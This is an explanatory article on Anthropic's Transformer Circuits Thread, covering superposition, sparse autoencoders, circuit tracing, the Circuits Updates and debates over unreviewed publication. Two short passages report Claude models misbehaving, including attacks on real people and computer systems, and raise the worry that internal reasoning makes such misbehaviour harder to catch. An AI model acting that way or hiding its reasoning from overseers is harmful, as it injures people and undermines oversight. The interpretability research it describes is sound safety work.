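# The Transformer Circuits Thread and Its Circuits Updates

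## What the site is and how it grew out of Distill

The Transformer Circuits Thread is the website where the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published its research since December 2021. The team studies what happens inside a language model between the prompt and the reply. The home page is a plain list of titles, newest first. Some link to very long papers full of interactive diagrams, and others to a few paragraphs about a single experiment. The "transformer" in the site's name is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. A "thread" is a running series of short pieces on one narrow topic, a format the site took from Distill, an online machine learning journal.

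The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The site's first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), compared the task to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues took it on for safety reasons. Developers and users keep finding new abilities in large models years after training, and some are harmful. Understanding the mechanisms might make it possible to explain these problems, find others and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built.

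Five years on, the team also has a more immediate reason. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) warned that developers may become less able to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because models now do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

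### Features, circuits and superposition

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. These numbers are the network's activations. A neuron is a single entry in such a list (strictly, only in a list where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately).

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the network represents, such as a left-facing curve in a picture or the mention of a particular famous person in a text. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and strength x₁, and feature 2 has direction W₂ and strength x₂, the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, with another term for each additional feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) adopted this picture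 in *Toy Models of Superposition* but found no definition of "feature" that fully satisfied them. They considered three and leaned towards one that identifies features with the neurons of a sufficiently large model, but thought it wiser not to commit too early.

A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. For example, several short-edge detectors can feed into a curve detector.

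A network is much easier to read when each neuron stands for one feature, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

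Three features in a plane are enough to show how that could work. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the same point, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network stores a feature by adding its arrow to the activations. It reads the feature back by taking the dot product of the activations with that arrow, which means multiplying the first entries together, multiplying the second entries together, and adding the results. Any two different arrows here have a dot product of −1/2. If only A is active, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A, −1/2 for B and −1/2 for C. The readings for B and C are errors, known as interference, because neither feature is present. But neural networks commonly contain a rectifier (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. It turns the readings into the correct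 values of 1, 0 and 0, so the two dimensions have held three features.

The trick fails when several features are active at once. With A and B both active, the activations are (1/2, √3/2) and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The rectifier changes the −1 to 0, which leaves the right features at half their true strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. The trick therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning seldom active. If each of the three is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 0.7% of cases, and the resulting error may harm a network's performance less than dropping a feature altogether.

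The same plane shows where polysemantic neurons would come from. If its two coordinates are neurons, the first responds to all three features, and the second goes up when B is active and down when C is, so neither neuron represents a single feature.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks trained on artificial data arrived at arrangements of this kind. One network was trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, it kept the two most important at right angles and lost the other three. When the five features were equally important and rarely active, their arrows formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon point partly in the same direction, so some of the interference is positive and a rectifier alone does not remove it. The network compensated by subtracting a small constant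 before the rectifier. The team thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

Someone who sees only the activations doesn't know what the arrows are or how many there are. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering them. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, so the method is also called dictionary learning. Given enough points from the plane above, a good one would learn A, B and C as dictionary entries and describe most of the nonzero points with just one of them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes such methods as expanding the neurons into components that come closer to having one meaning each. In real models, the method fails to capture part of the activity, which researchers call dark matter.

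Superposition is a disputed diagnosis. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image network on which the field did much of its early work. Cammarata took part in that work as the first-listed author of the project that the site grew out of.

### The Circuits thread at Distill

That project appeared in Distill, which Nielsen (2017) introduced on 20 March 2017 as a journal designed for the web. Its ideal article would combine explanation, code, data and interactive visualisation, so that readers could work directly with a machine learning model instead of reading about it in a PDF. On the journal's introductory page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, readers can hover over a diagram to see how a network shifts its attention across stored memories.

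In March 2020 Distill opened a thread on circuits in a single vision network, InceptionV1. The network has around 10,000 neurons, which is a lot, but few enough that a group could hope to study them one by one. The organisers thought that one circuit, or one small family of features, was a natural subject for a short paper, though an odd and narrow one by the field's standards.

Nine articles had come out by April 2021. The opening essay claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that meaningful circuits connect them, and that the same features and circuits recur across networks. A survey then sorted the neurons in the first five layers into groups, and later studies covered particular families, such as the neurons that detect curves. One article worked out an algorithm from the network's weights, then used the same ideas to build an artificial network from scratch to check that understanding.

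Distill invited experts in adjacent fields to write critical commentary, which was to appear alongside the thread's articles. Discussion took place in an open channel on the chat service Slack, where anyone could suggest an article and newcomers could ask for a small project. Earlier authors in the thread decided what to admit, and an uninvolved editor decided if they disagreed. Readers could report mistakes or propose changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. The editors described the contents as early-stage exploratory research and said the format might prove great or terrible. They planned to try two threads and then reconsider the format.

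Distill had a more conventional review process for its ordinary articles. It handled all reviews through GitHub and made them public when the article appeared.

### The hiatus and the new site

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus that might be extended indefinitely (Distill, 2021), and the journal has not resumed. The editors were volunteers with regular jobs, and several had burned out. They had spent more than 50 hours each on some early articles, helping with diagrams and prose, and they found it hard to support authors whom they might then have to reject. They had also come to think that most authors would do better to publish their own work. Chris Olah and Cammarata, who both wrote for the Circuits thread, were two of the four people who drafted the announcement.

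Papers already under review went ahead during the hiatus, and the editors let published threads add new articles, so the Circuits thread could continue. But Olah had moved to Anthropic, where the team studied language models and built its own site.

The founding statement on the home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* begins with the question "Can we reverse engineer transformer language models into human-understandable computer programs?" The team credited the Distill thread as its inspiration and said it would previously have submitted the work to Distill. Because the journal was on hiatus, the team followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who simply made websites for research projects.

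The site's first posts appeared within a week of each other, according to the dates in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed. On 17 December 2021 the team released recorded talks and a set of exercises on how networks implement algorithms in their parameters. On 22 December it published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and a description of Garcon, its software for examining large models. The next day it released PySvelte, a library that connects Python code to interactive web diagrams. In Anthropic's *Transformer Circuit Videos*, the team asked viewers to treat the talks like early results at a research group's meeting and to expect errors. The paper covered only toy transformers with at most two layers, while GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, had 96.

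The new site kept much of Distill's format. Its articles were still web pages with interactive diagrams, and they still formed a running series on one subject. The team also listed the old Distill thread at the bottom of the site's table of contents, as the earliest entry.

The people and the rules for contributing changed far more. Distill credited nine authors for the Circuits thread. *A Mathematical Framework* has 25, all at Anthropic, and Olah is the only person on both lists. The Distill thread had an open channel, invited critics and a rule for admitting articles, but the new site's founding statement mentions only possible future collaborations with other institutions. Distill had noted with approval that Ha's project sites stood alone and belonged to no particular institution, whereas this site's pages have Anthropic's name at the top.

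People outside Anthropic have since contributed by working with the company. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* while at Harvard. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported a project that Kola Ayonrinde led in the Anthropic Fellows Program.

### What the site publishes

The team posted 4 items in 2022, 7 in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, according to the feed that RSS Parrot relays. The items vary widely in length and polish.

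The long papers are the best known. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (21 May 2024), a typical example, applies a sparse autoencoder to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current commercial model, and reports the results. Preliminary notes are shorter and share a method before a full study of it exists. The note on sparse crosscoders (25 October 2024) is about finding features that stay consistent across a model's layers, or even across different models.

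The site also includes essays with little or no new data. *Interpretability Dreams* (24 May 2023) describes what the team's research at the time was meant to lay the foundations for. New tools have followed Garcon and PySvelte, including HeadVis (4 May 2026), an interactive display for studying attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one word to another. Some entries link to other sites. The cross-post *Activation Oracles* (19 December 2025) links to Anthropic's alignment blog, where researchers described training language models to answer questions about their own activations.

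The site's most frequent publications are the Circuits Updates, which are collections of short, informal research notes. The first appeared on 24 May 2023, and by the end of June 2026 there had been 19, about a third of everything on the site. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023) describes its contents as a mixture of emerging lines of research, on which the team expected to publish more within months, and minor points unlikely ever to become a paper. Each collection is named after a month, but they don't come out every month. None appeared between July 2023 and January 2024, or between November 2025 and the following June, when the May 2026 collection came out a day late.

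Some collections hold half a dozen notes and others only one. The October 2026 issue consists of a single report by Ayonrinde and Lindsey on an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a method for finding which concepts are present in a model's activations partway through its layers. The original method averages measurements from many positions in the text, and some are so noisy that they spoil the average. The new version sorts the activations into clusters, fits each cluster separately and largely discards those that give poor readings. The note covers this in two paragraphs and refers readers to a longer post on the forum LessWrong for the experiments. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also released the code and an interactive demonstration elsewhere online.

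## The case for and against publishing unreviewed and unfinished work

Each note in a Circuits Update lists its authors, and recent notes usually list an editor too. The team opens each issue by asking readers to treat the results like a colleague's informal remarks "at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper". Anthropic repeats the request in *Circuits Updates Sept 2024* (2024), a page on its main website that points readers to that issue.

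The editors are on the same team as the authors, and they swap roles. In May 2026 Harish Kamath edited a note that Nicholas Turner had co-written, and in June Turner edited one of Kamath's. Such an editor can improve a note but is not an independent judge of whether it should be published.

The site's feed lists two issues of the Updates in 2023, eight in 2024 and seven in 2025, and at least three have followed in 2026 (May, June and October). In 2025, issues came out every month from July to November. The team still called them "monthly updates" in the August and September introductions but had dropped the word "monthly" by November.

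Issues also have fewer items than they used to. The April 2024 issue had nine, including a recruitment notice, an essay on an obsolete theory of heat and a digest of papers by other groups. Since August 2025, almost every issue has had only one note.

### Two notes compared

The most practical item in the April 2024 issue is a recipe for training sparse autoencoders, by Tom Conerly and four colleagues. The autoencoder receives a list of activations x. It computes a strength fᵢ for each feature i in its dictionary, then adds up the features' arrows dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, to produce a reconstruction x̂:

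f(x) = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Wₑ, bₑ, b and the arrows are all numbers that the autoencoder learns. Training adjusts them to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for every active feature, equal to its strength times the length of its vector, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each x from few features. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. In a one-layer model with a dictionary of 131,072 features, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active features from about 100 to 20. A score for how well the model still predicts text from the reconstructions fell from 98% to 91%.

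*Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) fixed every feature vector at length 1 and penalized only the features' strengths. Without the fixed length, an autoencoder could have halved the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling every vector's length. Conerly and colleagues prevented this by multiplying each strength by its vector's length in the penalty, so they could let the lengths vary. They considered this their most important change. They also rescaled the activations to a standard size so that a given penalty coefficient λ would mean the same thing for different models.

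With large dictionaries, the old recipe had often produced many near-duplicate features and many "dead" ones that never activated. The new recipe worked for dictionaries of up to several million features, with fewer than 1% dead at the end of training. Conerly and colleagues gave default values for almost everything a reader would have to choose, including the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training steps.

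They were just as open about what they had not done. They had not tested each choice separately, and they had set the initial length of the arrows "in an unprincipled way". They had aimed only to lower the loss, although a lower loss does not guarantee more useful features. They also listed shrinkage as a remaining problem. For example, if a single feature has an arrow of length 1 and a true strength of 10, and λ is at its default of 5, the loss is (10 − f)² + 5f, where f is the autoencoder's estimate of the strength. The loss is smallest at f = 7.5, which is a quarter below the true strength.

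The October 2026 note on the J++ lens is much slighter. The lens refines the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are activations partway through the model and the outputs are those of its final layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey sorted the activations into clusters, filtered out spurious words and borrowed an improvement from the R-lens, a variant that had appeared on LessWrong. The result is still one table per layer, so J-lens users can swap it in directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported that it brought out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

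The October note is closer to an announcement than the April note, which gave enough detail for a reader to rebuild the method. The October note explains much less, but readers can try the lens at once because the demonstration runs on Qwen3.6-27B, a model from outside Anthropic. The demonstration is on Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, whose blog, *The Residual Stream*, presented the lens on 15 October. The evidence is on LessWrong, where anyone can comment.

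### The argument for self-publication

The fullest defence of publishing this way is the 2021 essay in which Distill's editors announced the journal's hiatus. Burnout was one reason for the hiatus, but the editors had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose, which was to get institutions to take interactive articles seriously. After four years, they thought that open-minded institutions would have respected good work wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones had not changed their minds.

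They also thought ordinary peer review gave people the wrong incentives. Authors have the most at stake but the least control, and reviewers have too many papers to read and no reason to hurry. When authors ask colleagues for comments instead, they have every reason to organise it quickly, and the colleagues can concentrate on being helpful because they don't have to accept or reject anything. Self-publishing also lets authors move fast, choose any format and write outside a journal's subject area.

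The editors doubted that peer review catches many errors. They argued that for every paper that matters to the general public, thousands are read only by the few researchers who would have reviewed them. They proposed concentrating review on important and controversial papers. In their experience, reviewers put in far more effort when the community cared about the paper and would see the review.

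The point about small audiences applied well to mechanistic interpretability. In the April 2024 recruitment notice, Olah and four colleagues estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Nearly everyone qualified to review a post on the site could read it themselves. But 17 of those positions were on Anthropic's team, so about a third of the potential reviewers worked for the publisher.

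The team's essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024) argues that qualitative work may be more central to interpretability than people are used to in other fields. Researchers often decide what a feature represents by reading passages that activate it. If those passages are the evidence, readers need to see many of them, and an interactive page suits this better than a PDF with a table of averages.

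Informal notes also let researchers publish weak results. In April 2024 Olah and three colleagues proposed training sparse autoencoders to account for how features affect the model's output, as well as how well they reconstruct its activations. They tried this briefly on a one-layer transformer, where the features looked about as good as the usual ones. They said the result was inconclusive, expected not to return to the idea for some months and suggested that someone else might pursue it. Few journals would publish such a result, but anyone planning the same experiment would want to know about it.

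### The objections

The Distill editors conceded that journal review can guard against false or irreproducible results, save readers from papers not worth their time, give junior researchers feedback and make rival groups answer each other's criticism. They thought double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, might also be fairer. Anthropic's researchers lose little feedback by skipping review because they have plenty of colleagues to ask. The bigger loss is that nobody outside the company can insist on another experiment before a paper appears.

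In *J-Space* (2026), a post whose title amounts to "much ado about not so much", Santiago Sánchez-Migallón of the Spanish AI and philosophy blog La Máquina de Von Neumann complained that everything AI companies produce bypasses academic peer review. For that reason, Sánchez-Migallón hesitated to call the J-lens paper an article rather than a technical report or preprint, and added that people who work around AI have to get used to this.

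The lack of peer review matters more when the models studied are closed. Outsiders cannot inspect the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the models the team has studied. Elie pointed out in *J-space, open models* that the J-lens paper also covered only one closed family of models. Journal reviewers would not have had access either, but they could have asked for a parallel experiment on an open model.

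Anthropic also sells the models it studies and decides which results to release. Readers can't tell how many experiments the team left out, or whether their results were less flattering. Peer review does little to fix this, because referees see only what authors submit. Notes on inconclusive experiments help a little, though the team also chooses which of those to publish.

The Distill essay defends unreviewed publication but makes an exception for papers where the public has a compelling interest in avoiding misinformation, such as COVID research. In 2021, a study of a two-layer toy transformer was far from meeting that description. But by December 2026, Lindsey was describing a team that investigates real incidents in which Claude misbehaved, including attacks on real people and computer systems, and helps explain the causes to the public. The argument that only a few specialists will read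 the work does not cover these investigations.

Researchers can also build on informal results before anyone has checked them. The J-lens paper came out on 6 July 2026. Someone improved the method in a forum post, Ayonrinde and Lindsey built on both in a note, and by mid-October the result was a public tool. The Distill editors hoped for this kind of speed, but people who use the tool may never see the request to treat the note like remarks at a lab meeting.

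### What outside checks have found

The team has sometimes arranged criticism itself. *Toy Models of Superposition* includes comments and replications by outside researchers, much as Distill had published critical commentary with its articles. However, Elhage and colleagues chose which researchers to ask.

Other checks came from people the team had not chosen. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested circuit tracing, the site's method for mapping the steps behind a single answer, on a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had studied how GPT-2 Small, an old open model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain neurons suppress years earlier than the one in the prompt and promote later ones. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire's researchers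 wrote their own version of Anthropic's procedure and looked for the same mechanism.

They found many relevant features without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study, but the results were messier. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it favoured 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. A third favoured even numbers after odd ones and also responded to phrases like "pros and cons".

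Goodfire concluded that the method finds interesting structure but may break a computation into different parts than the 2023 study did. Some of the mess may come from the test, since Goodfire picked its features using one prompt, while the 2023 study used many. The replication is good evidence that circuit tracing finds parts of a model that matter for a task. It is weaker evidence that the resulting diagram shows how the model does the task, and it can't confirm any particular finding about Claude.

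The J-lens has been received less well. *J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, compares it with the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's final output step directly to a middle layer. The J-lens gave the correct answer a worse rank than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. The experiment first used 30 text sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the J-lens paper, and increasing the number to 150 made almost no difference. This is a reason for caution, but 150 is still far fewer than 1,000. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and the method might work only in larger models.

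Elie's six experiments on open models are a newer kind of check. Elie, who is not a specialist, let Claude Fable help design the experiments and then run them almost unaided. Elie called everything on the page except a personal note "vibe coded", and said there would otherwise never have been time to do it. An outsider can now follow up a large laboratory's paper with very little labour, particularly when ready-made lenses for other models can be downloaded, as from the Hugging Face page *jacobian lens*. The follow-up needs checking too, and one of Anthropic's own models did most of the work on this one.

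Some of the public response resembles a referee's report. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* credits the method with finding something significant inside models, but warns that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the results are in. If a referee had made the same points, Gurnee and colleagues would have had to respond before publication.

The site's work also reaches peer review indirectly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) borrowed a test from one of the site's 2025 papers, in which a model must get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. It traced the computation through ordinary neurons rather than learned features. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and manipulating them changed the model's answer. The paper, which appeared at ICML, a leading peer-reviewed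 conference, supports the idea that models take such steps but casts doubt on whether finding them requires the site's tools.

### How the team corrects itself

The team has revised its work fairly often, usually in the Updates. The April 2024 recipe replaced one that was less than seven months old. In the same issue, Olah and Adam Jermyn wrote that softmax linear units, which the team had proposed in 2022 to make neurons easier to interpret, were not the right approach. Tom Henighan thought, also in that issue, that the superposition hypothesis itself might well turn out to be false. Henighan compared it to the theory that heat is a fluid, which was wrong but led Sadi Carnot to principles of heat engines that engineers still use.

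In July 2025 Olah recast *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* in terms of features, which the team could not yet extract from a model when it wrote the paper.

Corrections like these take little effort to publish, which probably makes them more common. They are also easy to miss. The verdict on softmax linear units appears in an announcement about a new working group, where readers of the 2022 paper would have no reason to look.

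A much larger correction has come from outside the team. If Cammarata is right, researchers misread the early evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, the network at the centre of the Distill thread. The misreading would have lasted for years even though the thread had both invited critics and an open channel for discussion. Cammarata also self-published this challenge, as an "informal research essay".

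### How much weight a note can bear

Another item from April 2024 shows what a good note can establish. Lindsey tested whether a model uses the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, or whether they only look meaningful to people. Lindsey zeroed or doubled individual features from the third layer of a four-layer transformer, measured how much worse the model became at predicting text, and compared this with the effect of same-size changes in other directions. The model was significantly more sensitive to the features than chance would predict.

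A reader can reasonably conclude that the result held in one small model, at one layer, and in the comparisons Lindsey thought to make. That is useful to anyone designing a similar experiment. It does not prove that Claude computes with such features, and a reader would need to check later work to know whether the team still holds the same view.

A full paper on the site usually has many more experiments and examples than a note, so readers can rule out more alternative explanations. But no independent referee had the power to stop its publication, and if it concerns Claude, outsiders can't repeat the central experiment. For both papers and notes, the most reassuring evidence is a replication on an open model by someone outside Anthropic.

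## The open problems the site named and what became of them

In July 2024 Chris Olah listed the main problems that still stood in the way of understanding a whole neural network. A year earlier, Olah (2024) wrote in *The Next Five Hurdles*, superposition would have headed the list. Sparse autoencoders had since made enough progress on it that other problems had come into view:

- Sparse autoencoders miss features, so an explanation built from them may leave out the one that matters.
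- Superposition can extend across layers. A tool that examines one layer at a time may then find only fragments of a feature, or find the same feature again and again.
- Attention heads may be in superposition too. If one head does several unrelated jobs and several heads share a job, a single head is as hard to read as a polysemantic neuron.
- Interference weights make features look connected when they have nothing to do with each other, so nobody can simply read a model's program off its weights.
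- Even a complete list of parts and connections might be too long to understand, so researchers need some way of zooming out.

Olah was fairly optimistic because few people had worked on these problems and researchers could tackle them in parallel, whereas superposition had often held up the work that came after it.

### Missing features

In the same issue, Olah explained why some features might never be found. The team had recently extracted 13 million features from a model, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, a full dictionary would need at least 100 times as many features, which is more than a billion, and most would be very rare.

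Finding rare features could take a prohibitive amount of computation. A dictionary 100 times as large takes roughly 100 times as much computation for each passage of text, and a feature 100 times as rare needs 100 times as much text to appear the same number of times. By that simple estimate, training would take 10,000 times as much computation. Olah called these rare features the "dark matter" of neural networks and thought they might be the vast majority of features, though he left open whether a much more efficient method could find them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) takes a narrower approach, using sparse autoencoders that specialise in rare concepts.

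The argument assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. A model might instead represent a shop by combining more common features, such as a neighbourhood, a type of business and a name, in which case a smaller dictionary would be enough.

The term "dark matter" soon acquired a second meaning. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used it for the error left over when an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations. Missing features may add little to this error. A dictionary could lack features for every coffee shop in San Francisco and lose almost no accuracy on average, because hardly any text mentions those shops. But the leftover error also affects ordinary text, where it makes the model's predictions much worse. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that inserting one autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes a model predict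 text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

Engels and colleagues tested whether a linear formula could predict an autoencoder's error, x − x̂, from the activations x. Working with open Gemma and Llama models, they fitted a matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It accounted for about half of the variation in the error, although the figure ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. A similar formula predicted the error's size better, with a headline figure of over 90% and a range of 70% to 95%. This suggests that the autoencoders systematically failed to capture whole regions of the activation space, rather than making scattered mistakes.

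The part of the error that the formula couldn't predict is more worrying, because making dictionaries bigger may never remove it. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries of the same sparsity shrank the predictable part but left the rest roughly constant. Engels and colleagues suspected that the undiscovered features were mainly in the predictable part and that the rest was something else. To check, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Those gaps are small, but the unpredictable part is more than harmless noise, since it worsened the model's text prediction about as much as its size would suggest.

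In the April 2025 Circuits Update, Brian Chen and Joshua Batson examined the ten most frequently active features in a dictionary of 30 million. The team had often dismissed such features as noise, but Chen and Batson found plausible meanings for six of the ten, many related to punctuation and grammar.

### Features that form curves

Olah's list assumed that researchers knew what kind of object a feature was. Another note in the July 2024 issue reopened that question in response to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which no single direction can represent. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use such circles for sums such as adding a number of days to a weekday.

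Olah conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had combined two claims. One is that every feature is a single direction. The other is that features behave linearly, meaning that when several features are present their vectors add, and that making a feature stronger lengthens its vector without changing its meaning. Olah thought the second claim mattered far more. If it were false, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as what a model's weights mean.

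A circle can satisfy the second claim. If an arrow runs from the centre to each day, its angle gives the day and its length gives the strength, so doubling the arrow for Tuesday gives a stronger Tuesday, not a Wednesday. But seven arrows in a circle could also be seven ordinary features. Olah suggested that if a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous feature rather than seven ordinary ones.

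In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that paired each weekday with 22 different hours. The hour moved the activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far as the hour did. Pushing the activations towards the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted. In ordinary web text, the activations for weekdays also clustered around seven "spokes", with little in between. For weekdays, then, the older picture of separate directions fits the evidence rather well.

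The best evidence for a continuous curve comes from the site's own study of counting. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. (A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent.) Suppose lines can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. A word that needs nine characters, including the space before it, must go on the next line. The model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it has to add up their lengths to know how full the line is.

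Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Ten dictionary features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so their relative strengths show where in the overlap the count falls. The curve is a compromise between 150 separate dimensions, which would be wasteful, and a single straight line, which would make nearby counts too hard to tell apart.

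Attention heads compute how much room is left on the line by rotating the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width. In a simplified version on a circle, a count of c sits at an angle of c degrees and a width of w at w degrees, and a head turns the count forward by 5 degrees. The dot product of the two unit vectors is then cos(w − c − 5), which is largest when five characters remain. Combining several heads with different offsets gives a precise estimate, which the model then combines with the length of the next word.

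When Gurnee and colleagues replaced only the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line, which is strong evidence that it uses the curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar position features in open models, although automatically generated labels often failed to describe what the features did.

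Researchers disagree about how much such curves damage the idea of features as directions. Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, a view on which curves refine the theory. The ten features do reconstruct the curve closely. Lewis Smith is more sceptical in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Engels, Smith and Tegmark summarise the argument as saying that the evidence supports only a weak version of the theory, in which some features are linear and others may not be.

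The counting curve is a counterexample to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but it is compatible with Olah's two rules about adding and scaling. A feature that breaks those rules would be a stronger challenge. Engels, Smith and Tegmark cite one candidate, an "onion-like" representation that other researchers found in recurrent networks trained on artificial data. That finding does not establish whether large language models rely on anything similar.

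Curves also make missing features harder to count. The extra entries in a larger dictionary might just divide one curve into shorter stretches, which would reduce the error without finding new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines this connection between geometry and dictionary size.

### Superposition across layers and in attention

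In October 2024 the team introduced the crosscoder, its first answer to superposition across layers. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers at once. Each feature has a single strength but a separate direction for each layer, so a feature that persists through ten layers needs only one entry, whereas ten autoencoders might each have learned their own. Researchers can also use crosscoders to compare two models, such as a model before and after chat training, but the penalty that keeps features sparse can then create misleading differences. Julian Minder and colleagues worked on this problem in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, listed in Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*.

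In March 2025 the team moved from describing activations to imitating the computation that produces them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and every later one. This shortens circuits, because several steps that only pass a feature along can become one. For an 18-layer model, the largest version matched the original model's next token on 50% of prompts, from a test set that excluded prompts the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

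Errors build up from layer to layer, so for each prompt under study Ameisen and colleagues add the missing amounts back as unexplained parts. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but they warned that the original model might still reach it by a different mechanism. A LessWrong post of February 2026, indexed on GreaterWrong's *transformer circuits* page, argues that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn unfaithful circuits. The problem may be less serious than Olah feared, since Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that what a neuron adds to the model keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

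Circuit tracing originally held attention fixed. It could show what information a head had moved, but not why the head had looked at one word and ignored another. In July 2025 the team published a method that explains attention through pairs of features. A head computes a score for each pair of positions by multiplying the activations at one by a learned matrix M and then by the activations at the other. If those activations are sums of features with strengths fᵢ and gⱼ and directions dᵢ and dⱼ, the score is also a sum:

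score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ M dⱼ)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so with 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs to sort through. More attention to one word also means less for the others, so the pairs behind one score are only part of the explanation. The method explains what a head did on a particular prompt, but it doesn't separate the head's various functions. In 2026 Turner and colleagues still thought that the four heads of their one-layer transformer were probably polysemantic.

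### Interference weights

Interference weights come from the same overlap between feature directions that caused the false readings of −1/2 in the three-arrow example. To make these weights visible, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained two small networks from different random starts to compress the same 100 features into 20 dimensions. The real connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference varied independently between them.

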